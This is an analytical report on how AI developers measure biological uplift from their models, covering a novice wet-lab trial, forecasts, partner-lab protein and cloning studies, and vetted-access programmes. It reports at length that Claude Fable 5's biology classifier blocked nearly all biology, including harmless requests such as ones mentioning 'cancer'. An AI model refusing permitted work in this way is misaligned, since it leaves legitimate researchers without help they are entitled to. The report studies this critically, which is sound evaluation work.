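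The trial provides firmer evidence about the success rate. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true rate for beginners with these models was probably between 2 and 13 percent, far below the 40 percent the team had planned for. It is harder to say whether 13 percent would be reassuring, because participants had only eight weeks and a determined person could take longer. But participants were also given a laboratory and supplies, which someone working alone would have to find, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

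A few unusually capable people probably account for most of the completions. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. The main comparison therefore depends heavily on which group those few people happened to be in.

The individual tasks had more successes to compare:

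| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

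Cell culture shows the best sign of a real benefit. The difference between the groups with and without models just missed statistical significance overall (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without (p = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one result near the cutoff would not be surprising even if models had no effect.

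The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Because the same people appear across the steps, this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. It still suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if they did not help them finish.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model, which uses the results from each task to help estimate the effect on the others and accounts for differences in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at about 86 percent.

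This is weaker evidence than a planned outcome. The team did the analysis after the trial because the planned comparisons had too few successes, then chose one of four versions of the statistical model. Even honest researchers can make such choices in ways that favour an interesting answer. The concern is fairly mild here, since the team used a standard criterion to choose and the other versions gave similar pooled estimates.

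A more serious problem is that the method is reasonable only if AI helps about equally with every task. For the three core tasks together, it gives a ratio of 1.32, although the ratio in the raw data was 0.79, because it also uses data from tasks that many more people completed. This estimate would be misleading if AI helps with cell culture but not with cloning. In the chat logs, participants got usable instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers about cloning, which suggests that AI doesn't help equally with both.

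Hong and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence against an average effect larger than 2.6-fold. It does not rule out a doubling, the cutoff Anthropic chose in one of its planning trials.

### Why the models did not help more

People with the models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

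Opinions like these are poor evidence of the models' effect. Participants who had models lost confidence in them even while doing somewhat better at cell culture than the control group. But the preference for YouTube makes sense, because a video can show what careful technique and healthy cells look like much better than a written answer can.

Many participants probably got less out of the models than they could have. Everyone had four hours of general training in using them, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a photograph to ChatGPT or Gemini (the team could not get image data for Claude). Heavier users did not do clearly better at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable advantage.

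The models also contributed to the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task, which begins with a design decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. Only 29 people with models made their last attempt with a design that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the laboratory work may have been as high as 41 percent. The original count implied 21 percent because it included all 56 people who had requested the right materials, many of whom had also requested wrong materials and then used them. That lower rate had made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

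The 41 percent success rate probably overstates beginners' manual skills, because people who got the design right were likely more capable in other ways too. Still, 31 of the 60 people who requested any materials went wrong at a stage that needed no manual skill. If all 31 had started with a sound design and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, the group's success rate at cloning would have been about 32 percent instead of 16, well above the control group's 18. This calculation is optimistic, but it shows how much a more accurate model might have changed the result.

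Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This finding is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but it isn't a measurement of uplift, because nobody gave beginners the corrected advice and watched how they used it.

### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

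| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although none of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. The virologists' main error was expecting the work to be much easier for beginners than it was. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 42% (a ratio of 1.42) than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists' lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that they overrated AI.

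Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems about right for a trial with nine successes.

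The forecasters would react more strongly to a clear positive result. If a future trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with models and 5 percent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The estimate would only roughly double despite the fivefold uplift in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and because accidents and skilled people also contribute to the risk.

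After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected that 7 percent of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. That range is far too narrow for a trial with a new set of models. The forecasters had guessed too high for 2025, and they seem to have then kept their new forecasts too close to the actual result. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

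### Cost, staff and release schedules

A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped run the trial and says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher puts the cost of the benchmark LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million, so money does not explain why trials are so much rarer than benchmarks. The researcher thinks the shortage is of people, especially those who are good at running a complicated operation.

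Timing is a harder problem because companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The team gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they were released, but Opus 4.1 arrived only four days before the trial ended. The preprint came out almost six months after the last session.

The METR researcher therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models. Companies would keep running benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show what the scores mean for real people. This schedule makes sense where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial reveals a problem. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw them, or where even a few months of exposure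 would be too dangerous.

According to the researcher, adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone uses a shared pool of models, as they did in 2025. A trial that compared models would need a separate group for each, and the 2025 result shows that even 77 people per group can be too few. The researcher also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the recent classifiers probably took months to develop.

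The newest models in the trial are now more than 15 months old, and scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen considerably since the trial began. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warned that their figures were unsuitable as a worst-case estimate even in 2025, and they are less suitable now. Companies that cite the trial as evidence that beginners can't use current models in the laboratory are relying on results from older models.

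### Beginners or experts?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so they should benefit from a new ability well before beginners do. If so, by the time beginners succeed in a trial, a company's models may already have spent a year or more helping people who were much closer to succeeding. Past cases also give some reason to worry about trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in its weapons programmes, and American investigators attributed the 2001 letter attacks to a senior biodefence researcher.

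One reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a massive scale, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 people with a biology PhD. If a model raised each novice's chance of success by 1 in 100,000 and each expert's by 1 in 100, it would add 0.003 expected successes among the novices and 0.002 among the experts. The total increase would be larger for novices even though the model helped each expert a thousand times as much. But these probabilities are invented, and the result reverses if the model doesn't raise novices' chances at all. The calculation also ignores the possibility that an expert's attack would be much more harmful.

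The trial also fits companies' thresholds reasonably well. Most of the participants had slightly less training than the science graduates in Anthropic's example for CB-1, and OpenAI's High threshold also concerns novices. A trial with experts would provide little evidence about whether a model has reached CB-1 or High, but much more about whether it has reached CB-2 or Critical.

The critics are probably right that trials of expert uplift would give earlier warning, but that is a reason to run both kinds of trial. The METR researcher agrees that the 2025 trial directly addressed only one kind of threat and wants pilot studies of expert uplift to start now. These studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

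Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. A postdoc with three years at the bench and a professor with twenty are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the stronger people in one group. A crossover design would avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a matched task without it, so that people are compared with themselves. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, a crossover trial needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial with 15 experts would be as precise as an ordinary trial with 150.

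Testing the same experts with and without a model is difficult mainly because they remember what they learn. An expert who uses the model first may still apply its advice when working without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Researchers can have half the experts start without the model, but that only halves the distortion. They would also need two equally difficult tasks where doing one doesn't prepare experts for the other. In 2024 OpenAI planned to test experts as well as novices in the laboratory, but no published trial seems to have done so yet.

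## Experiments in which AI models work with partner laboratories

Developers also test models in professional laboratories, where the model decides what to try, trained scientists or robots carry it out, and the laboratory measures the physical result. In the Los Alamos and Active Site trials, by contrast, beginners did the work and could ask a model for advice. Beginners' mistakes can't affect the results of partner experiments, so a failure is better evidence about the model's ideas. But these studies rarely include scientists doing the same job without the model, so they usually don't measure uplift. They test whether a model can come up with something that works, which is more relevant to CB-2 and Critical than to CB-1 and High.

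### Improving a cloning method

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria that copy them. OpenAI ran the study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. They chose this procedure partly because it is harmless and partly because it suits this kind of experiment, since its ingredients are known, a round takes a day or two, and success can be measured by counting the correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA. Choices within the procedure also affect one another, so improving it takes some understanding of how it works.

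In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the joining step. Scientists tried them and counted the bacterial colonies, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. For the other step, getting the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 made 13 proposals in a single round. The prompts were standardised and people added only clarifying questions, but they had chosen the problem and the measure of success. They also postponed proposals that needed materials the laboratory didn't have.

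The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the original procedure. GPT-5's mechanism applies to the joining step, which became 2.6 times as efficient. A simple change to the other step, similar to one that other scientists had already reported, made that step 36 times as efficient. OpenAI therefore gave the mechanism too much credit when it wrote that GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x". The two gains are closer to multiplicative (2.6 × 36 ≈ 94), though OpenAI calls them additive.

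In the first screen, the scientists measured each variant only once, which tends to make the top-scoring variants look better than they are. If all 44 variants of the joining step were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 30 percent, the best one would look about two-thirds better than average by luck alone. When the scientists retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. They therefore repeated the final comparisons three times and sequenced the clones. They also ran the new joining method without the ingredients GPT-5 had added, and efficiency fell, so the other changes to the method could not explain the gain.

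The study didn't compare GPT-5 with people. A cloning specialist with the same 57 attempts might have found most of the improvement, or none of it. The 79-fold figure compares two procedures, and doesn't mean that GPT-5 made anyone 79 times better at cloning. OpenAI says that the improvements are specific to its set-up, and that it doesn't expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes.

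Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that carries out laboratory work from plain-English instructions. Using one of GPT-5's first-round proposals, the robot improved on the standard method 2.13-fold, compared with 2.39-fold when people did the work, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies as they did. The robot's results were good enough to show which procedure was better, but careful handling still made a large difference to the yield.

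### Protein production in an automated laboratory

For its next study, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots run experiments that people order through software. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of cell machinery instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, a program rejected any that the robots couldn't make, and the laboratory returned the data. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

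The materials for one gram of a standard test protein had cost at least $698. SynBioBeta reported that the new mixture cut this by 40 percent, to $422. The amount of protein per litre also rose by 27 percent. This would mean that a litre of the mixture became about 23 percent cheaper and that the rest of the saving came from the higher yield.

GPT-5 beat the previous record only after OpenAI gave it a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, and it then took three rounds and two months. By that point it also had data from earlier rounds, so the tools may not fully explain the improvement. Still, OpenAI would have underestimated the model if it had stopped the experiment before adding the tools. Weak elicitation can therefore distort the results of a laboratory study as easily as those of a benchmark.

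It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from trying 36,000 mixtures. Other researchers had already used machine learning on the same problem. OpenAI compared its result with the best published cost, but a fairer test would have compared it with a conventional search program given the same robots and number of attempts. The study also covered only one protein in one system, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant.

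One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to do the full engineering or synthesis work without people. The Ginkgo study resembles this case more closely than the cloning study does, because the model both planned the experiments and interpreted the data. But specialists had built the laboratory and were running it for the model.

### Designing proteins that bind to a target

OpenAI and Anthropic have had outside laboratories make and test proteins that their models designed. The proteins are supposed to bind to a chosen target, as many medicines do, and the main measure is the hit rate, the share of designs that bind. Laboratory tests are particularly useful in this field. When describing an earlier protein model, OpenAI wrote that computer-based evaluations in the field are "often of limited value", because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

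OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported evidence of binding for all five targets in its first experiment. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026), the partner was the protein company Onava. For Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the laboratory companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested designs for 15 targets and found binders for 14.

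| Model | Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| GPT-6 family | New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| GPT-6 family | Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | New proteins for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 (26.8%) |

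In the experiments with hit rates of 70 and 66 percent, the GPT-6 models started from antibodies that already worked and only had to keep them working. Those rates therefore don't mean that the models are several times better at designing antibodies than at designing small proteins.

GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent is lower than the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. With 322 designs, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the targets or the laboratory tests could.

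In the experiment with 322 designs, OpenAI's models designed only the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code, although OpenAI emphasised that they could design proteins this way without specialised biology models. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. The 10.9 percent hit rate was therefore the result of using both kinds of model, and it would probably have been lower without the specialised ones.

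In June, OpenAI's models scored close to zero on the computer test in which they had to pick a working protein from five candidates. Five months later, a newer model contributed to successful designs for all five targets. Choosing a good design and creating one are different skills, and specialised software can do the choosing. So a model that scores very low on one part of a task may still be useful for the task as a whole.

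Claude instead ran existing design software, which Anthropic says usually takes computational experts days or weeks of laborious work. This makes the result relevant to CB-2, which depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. A model may be able to do that by running existing tools well, without inventing a better design method.

pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reported hit rates of 26.7 percent for Mythos Preview and 22.6 percent for Opus 4.8 when each worked on all the targets in one session. Here too, the rate rose with more effort, reaching 35.1 percent when Claude worked on one target at a time. A typical design project has a hit rate of 10 to 15 percent. Adaptyv Bio also found that Claude beat the hit rates in Adaptyv's own design contests, one of which had attracted hundreds of expert designers. Of these studies, this comes closest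 to having a human baseline, though the contestants worked under different conditions.

Anthropic reported every design, including failures, except 120 aimed at a sixteenth target that clumped together during testing. Counting all 120 as failures would lower the overall hit rate only slightly, to 24.6 percent.

OpenAI also tested an unreleased research model, but on a computer benchmark. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a specified feature, 43.7 percent of the model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A week earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 High for biology. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 has reached the Critical level but is not certain. The same question applies to the unreleased model, because the Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

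### Other laboratory work by Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has several other partnerships but has published few detailed measurements from them. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic is working with them to find out how Claude can help develop medicines and where it needs to improve. Google has had outside scientists test ideas from its AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini models. In 2025, for example, Stanford researchers tested its suggested treatments for liver scarring on lab-grown human tissue.

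Anthropic also runs its own laboratory. In September 2026, the company announced the laboratory's first result, an enzyme system whose function is still unknown, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Human scientists do all the bench work, and the laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect people, according to the company's statements in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). According to the same article, a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying these enzymes for four years.

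The dispute shows that a laboratory can't confirm that nobody had an idea before, even when it can confirm that an enzyme exists or that a protein binds. A company that tests whether its model can help create novel threats therefore needs people who know a field's unpublished work as well as its published papers.

### Several weeks of work in a simulation

Partner experiments are slow, and the model usually makes only one kind of decision. In Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had a much longer task, several weeks of work without guidance. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-tiered assessment to check its first findings.

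The simulation tests whether a model can detect a small early error without help, before it ruins the rest of a project that lasts weeks. The cloning study could not test this because GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure but people did the rest, and they would have noticed an obvious mistake. A simulation also lets researchers repeat the same project with different models, which would be very expensive with real samples.

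The simulator's weakness is that its rules determine whether an experiment works. The model will never have to deal with a common cause of failure if the simulator's makers left it out, and a good plan may fail if they made a rule too strict. Carrying out some of the model's plans in a real laboratory would show how far to trust the simulation, and failed plans would be as informative as successful ones.

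Because OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern, no score on the test would by itself require the company to act. To set one, OpenAI could have scientists do the same simulated project with and without the model. It would then know whether the model's performance was ordinary for a trained person or well beyond it. OpenAI should choose the threshold before the next model takes the test.

### What a harmless task can show about a dangerous one

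Results from these harmless proxy tasks are likely to carry over, at least partly, to dangerous work, because cloning and protein production are general tools of biology, and a model that can diagnose problems in one procedure can probably do so in others.

But researchers choose proxy tasks that are easy to study, which can make models look more capable than they would be elsewhere. The cloning task had a clear measure of success and gave results within two days. A dangerous project may have no safe or quick way to find out whether something worked, so a model that relies on trial and error would lose much of its advantage. It isn't clear how much GPT-5 relied on trial and error. In the comparison with the robot, GPT-5's best first-round proposal gave a 2.39-fold gain when people carried it out, not far below the 2.6-fold gain of the eventual winner. These figures come from separate experiments,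 but they suggest that GPT-5 found much of the improvement to the joining step in the first round.

Failure on a proxy task can also be misleading. The model may have lacked the right tools, as GPT-5 did at first in the Ginkgo study, or the harmless task may be harder than the dangerous one. Designing a new protein requires invention, whereas the CB-1 and High thresholds concern known threats, for which a person may only need reliable help with established methods. A model that fails at protein design could therefore still cross either threshold.

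Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how strong the evidence is in each direction. If D means that the model could give serious help with the dangerous task, then after a result on the proxy task

odds of D after = odds of D before × P(result if D) / P(result if not D)

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 percent estimate that the model has the dangerous ability. The table shows how that estimate would change with an easy proxy task and with a hard one. All the probabilities are invented.

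| Proxy task | Chance of passing with the dangerous ability | Chance of passing without it | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Hard | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

Passing the easy task barely changes the estimate, because most harmless models would pass too, but failing it is very reassuring. Passing the hard task is alarming, while failing it is only mildly reassuring because many dangerous models would also fail.

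The cloning study was probably closer to an easy task than a hard one, at least for a model trained on as much text as GPT-5, because feedback was quick and skilled people did the bench work. GPT-5's success is therefore a modest reason for concern, and a failure would have been better evidence of safety. Designing proteins from scratch is harder, so success there should worry evaluators more. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a developer could say in advance whether it had chosen an easy or a hard task and what it would conclude from each result. Using several tasks of increasing difficulty would help more than repeating one, because it would show roughly where a model starts to fail.

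### Safety evidence that is also advertising

Developers can present the same laboratory result as an achievement or as a warning, and they have mostly presented the partner studies as achievements. OpenAI gave the cloning result first to Axios, which published it under the headline *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), although human scientists had done the laboratory work. Anthropic used laboratory tests to promote Mythos 5.1, reporting that on three targets the model's designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in Adaptyv Bio's contests.

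OpenAI also presented the cloning study as safety work and said that it would inform the company's risk assessments. But its articles on cloning and on protein production end with nearly identical paragraphs saying that the results "may have implications for biosecurity". Neither article explains what those implications are, or what result would have led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Both articles cover the model's usefulness in detail but include very little about how the results affected the company's judgement of risk.

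Companies also have more reason to announce a 79-fold improvement than a partnership that produced nothing. If a company ran ten projects and published only the three that worked, outsiders would overestimate how often its models succeed. For safety, overestimating a model is less dangerous than underestimating it, but the unpublished failures would show what models can't yet do, so a company arguing that its model is below a threshold has a reason to publish them. Anthropic reduced reporting bias within its protein design study by including all the failed designs. Publishing a list of partner projects before the results come in would reduce it across studies.

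The partners often have something to gain too. Twist Bioscience sells laboratory services, and it published a marketing flyer about its part in the Claude study, *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, and its staff co-wrote the study that showed what its automated laboratory could do. Neither interest is a strong reason to doubt the measurements. Twist earns money from testing proteins whether or not they bind, and Adaptyv Bio tested the Claude designs separately.

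Investments create a more direct conflict. OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025, a month before it published the cloning study, and its article on the study does not mention this. OpenAI also developed a protein model with Retro Biosciences, a company in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested $180 million, according to The Decoder. Such ties could influence which projects the partners choose and which results they publish, so developers should disclose them alongside the results. A financial tie does not itself make a measurement wrong, and the sequencing and repeated measurements in the cloning study would have caught many honest errors.

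## Access to capable models for vetted biology researchers

The laboratories in these experiments worked directly with the developers. Most other biologists use public models, whose safeguards often block legitimate research because it resembles dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

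Developers are trying to solve this problem with trusted access, in which they vet researchers and give approved ones a model with fewer restrictions. The approach depends on developers being able to tell honest users from dangerous ones, and there is little public evidence of how well they do that.

### Blocked biology in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier detected a biology request, it sent the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

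Users soon complained. The news story *It blocked us at 'hello'* quoted Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow use of the model for "non-research lab management systems".

Outside testers found the same pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another company, Artificial Analysis, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on only about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Many users would therefore rarely have noticed the filter, but biologists could hardly use the model.

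Some biologists also had to pay for requests that Fable 5 never answered. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic bills for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. This makes it more expensive to probe a filter, but honest researchers are charged the same as attackers.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered about 85 percent fewer fallbacks. The change benefited students, clinicians, and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results.

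Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the 85 percent figure more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Research and development questions in the life sciences still went to an Opus model.

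Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no rate. Readers need to know both how often a filter misses dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, because a filter that blocks everything never misses a dangerous request. SecureBio's BioTIER test covers both types of error, using harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk prompts.

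Most of the requests that even a good filter blocks will be harmless, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose 10 in every million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It would then block about 20,000 harmless requests and 9 or 10 malicious ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85 percent would still leave about 3,000, or roughly 300 for each malicious request blocked. These rates are invented, but any filter that relies only on the request will have this problem at realistic rates. Knowing who is asking gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain.

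### How an organisation gets GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its vetting works. It launched its life-science model on 16 April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States and named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its first users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations seeking access to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong governance and safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

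An authorised representative of the organisation applies, verifies its identity and describes the research and intended use. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation's mission is legitimate, the proposed use is credible, and the applicant can govern the research and control access to the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should make it harder to gain access through a fake company. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work in biosecurity, public health and biodefence.

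After approval, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and activates the model. The customer must limit access to people who need it, remove those who no longer do, and have controls against misuse by insiders. OpenAI therefore vets mainly the institution, and much of the responsibility for individual scientists falls to their employer. This is probably unavoidable, since OpenAI cannot monitor how each scientist behaves at work, but it means that the protection is limited by the quality of the customer's own controls.

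OpenAI gave approved users GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June version, which it had trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it has the same cybersecurity restrictions as GPT-5.5.

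For many users, GPT‑Rosalind's missing restrictions may matter more than its extra training. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the specialised model beat GPT-5.5 by only one to seven points on tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics and laboratory work. That improvement is modest, whereas getting an answer instead of a refusal can make a project possible. OpenAI could show how much this matters by publishing how often GPT-5.5 refuses approved scientists' requests.

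Without real-time blocking, OpenAI relies on monitoring after the fact. It uses automated classifiers, signs of unusual activity in an account or organisation, information from customers and, where available, review by specialists. It looks for weapons work, unauthorised access and use outside the approved purpose. It can then ask the customer for information, or narrow or revoke access.

Monitoring of this kind works better against a long project, where OpenAI may notice a pattern before the user has everything they need, than against a single answer, which OpenAI cannot take back once the user has read it. It may also deter people whose names and employers OpenAI knows. How much OpenAI can see depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information OpenAI receives.

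### From research preview to two tiers

OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. In June it opened applications to organisations worldwide and offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The September announcement described the model as available globally, but OpenAI had already said this in June. The main change was that the model left research preview on 11 September and became a regular product, still with a vetting process and with published prices to take effect on 5 October.

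On 15 October, OpenAI opened a separate route for university laboratories, announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, which gives eligible laboratories sponsored access. A laboratory at an American university applies through its principal investigator or another designated lead. Each laboratory needs its own approval, so a university email address is not enough.

OpenAI's programme now has two tiers, Discovery and Research, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Its users get the 5.5 model with additional safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, and organisations with Discovery access need another review to join it.

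The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. OpenAI's addendum of 30 October lists trust-based access among the safeguards for this generation too, along with safeguards in the model's behaviour and in the system around it. For Enterprise customers, the model stays off during a two-week preview unless an administrator turns it on.

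| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations worldwide | The 5.5 model, with stricter monitoring than Research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations worldwide, after additional review | The 5.5 Research model and, for some, the GPT-6 version |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access, without the programming interface (API) |
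| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defensive tools, worldwide | Free use through the API |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

Two tiers are better than one because they let OpenAI offer limited access, rather than only full access or none. A small company that mostly needs help with data analysis can get a useful model without being trusted with the most capable one. Both tiers cover internal work only, so customers can't build products that give unvetted people access to the model.

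### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, while all other safeguards stay on. Because Mythos and Fable share one underlying model, Anthropic can loosen one filter for one group of users without training a separate model.

Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it launched Mythos 5.1. Only a set of American organisations could use the model then, but Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to other domestic and international partners. OpenAI's programme was already open to applicants worldwide. Government involvement may help Anthropic recognise front organisations, because intelligence agencies have information about applicants that a company lacks. It may also make it harder for a vaccine laboratory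 to get access if its country has poor relations with the United States, even if the laboratory does good work.

Neither company's approach is clearly safer. Anthropic's real-time filter can still stop some requests from a dangerous applicant who passes vetting. But a filter strict enough to do this will also block requests from some of the researchers the programme is meant to serve, and they may go back to a model with weaker safeguards.

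### Biodefence and the national laboratories

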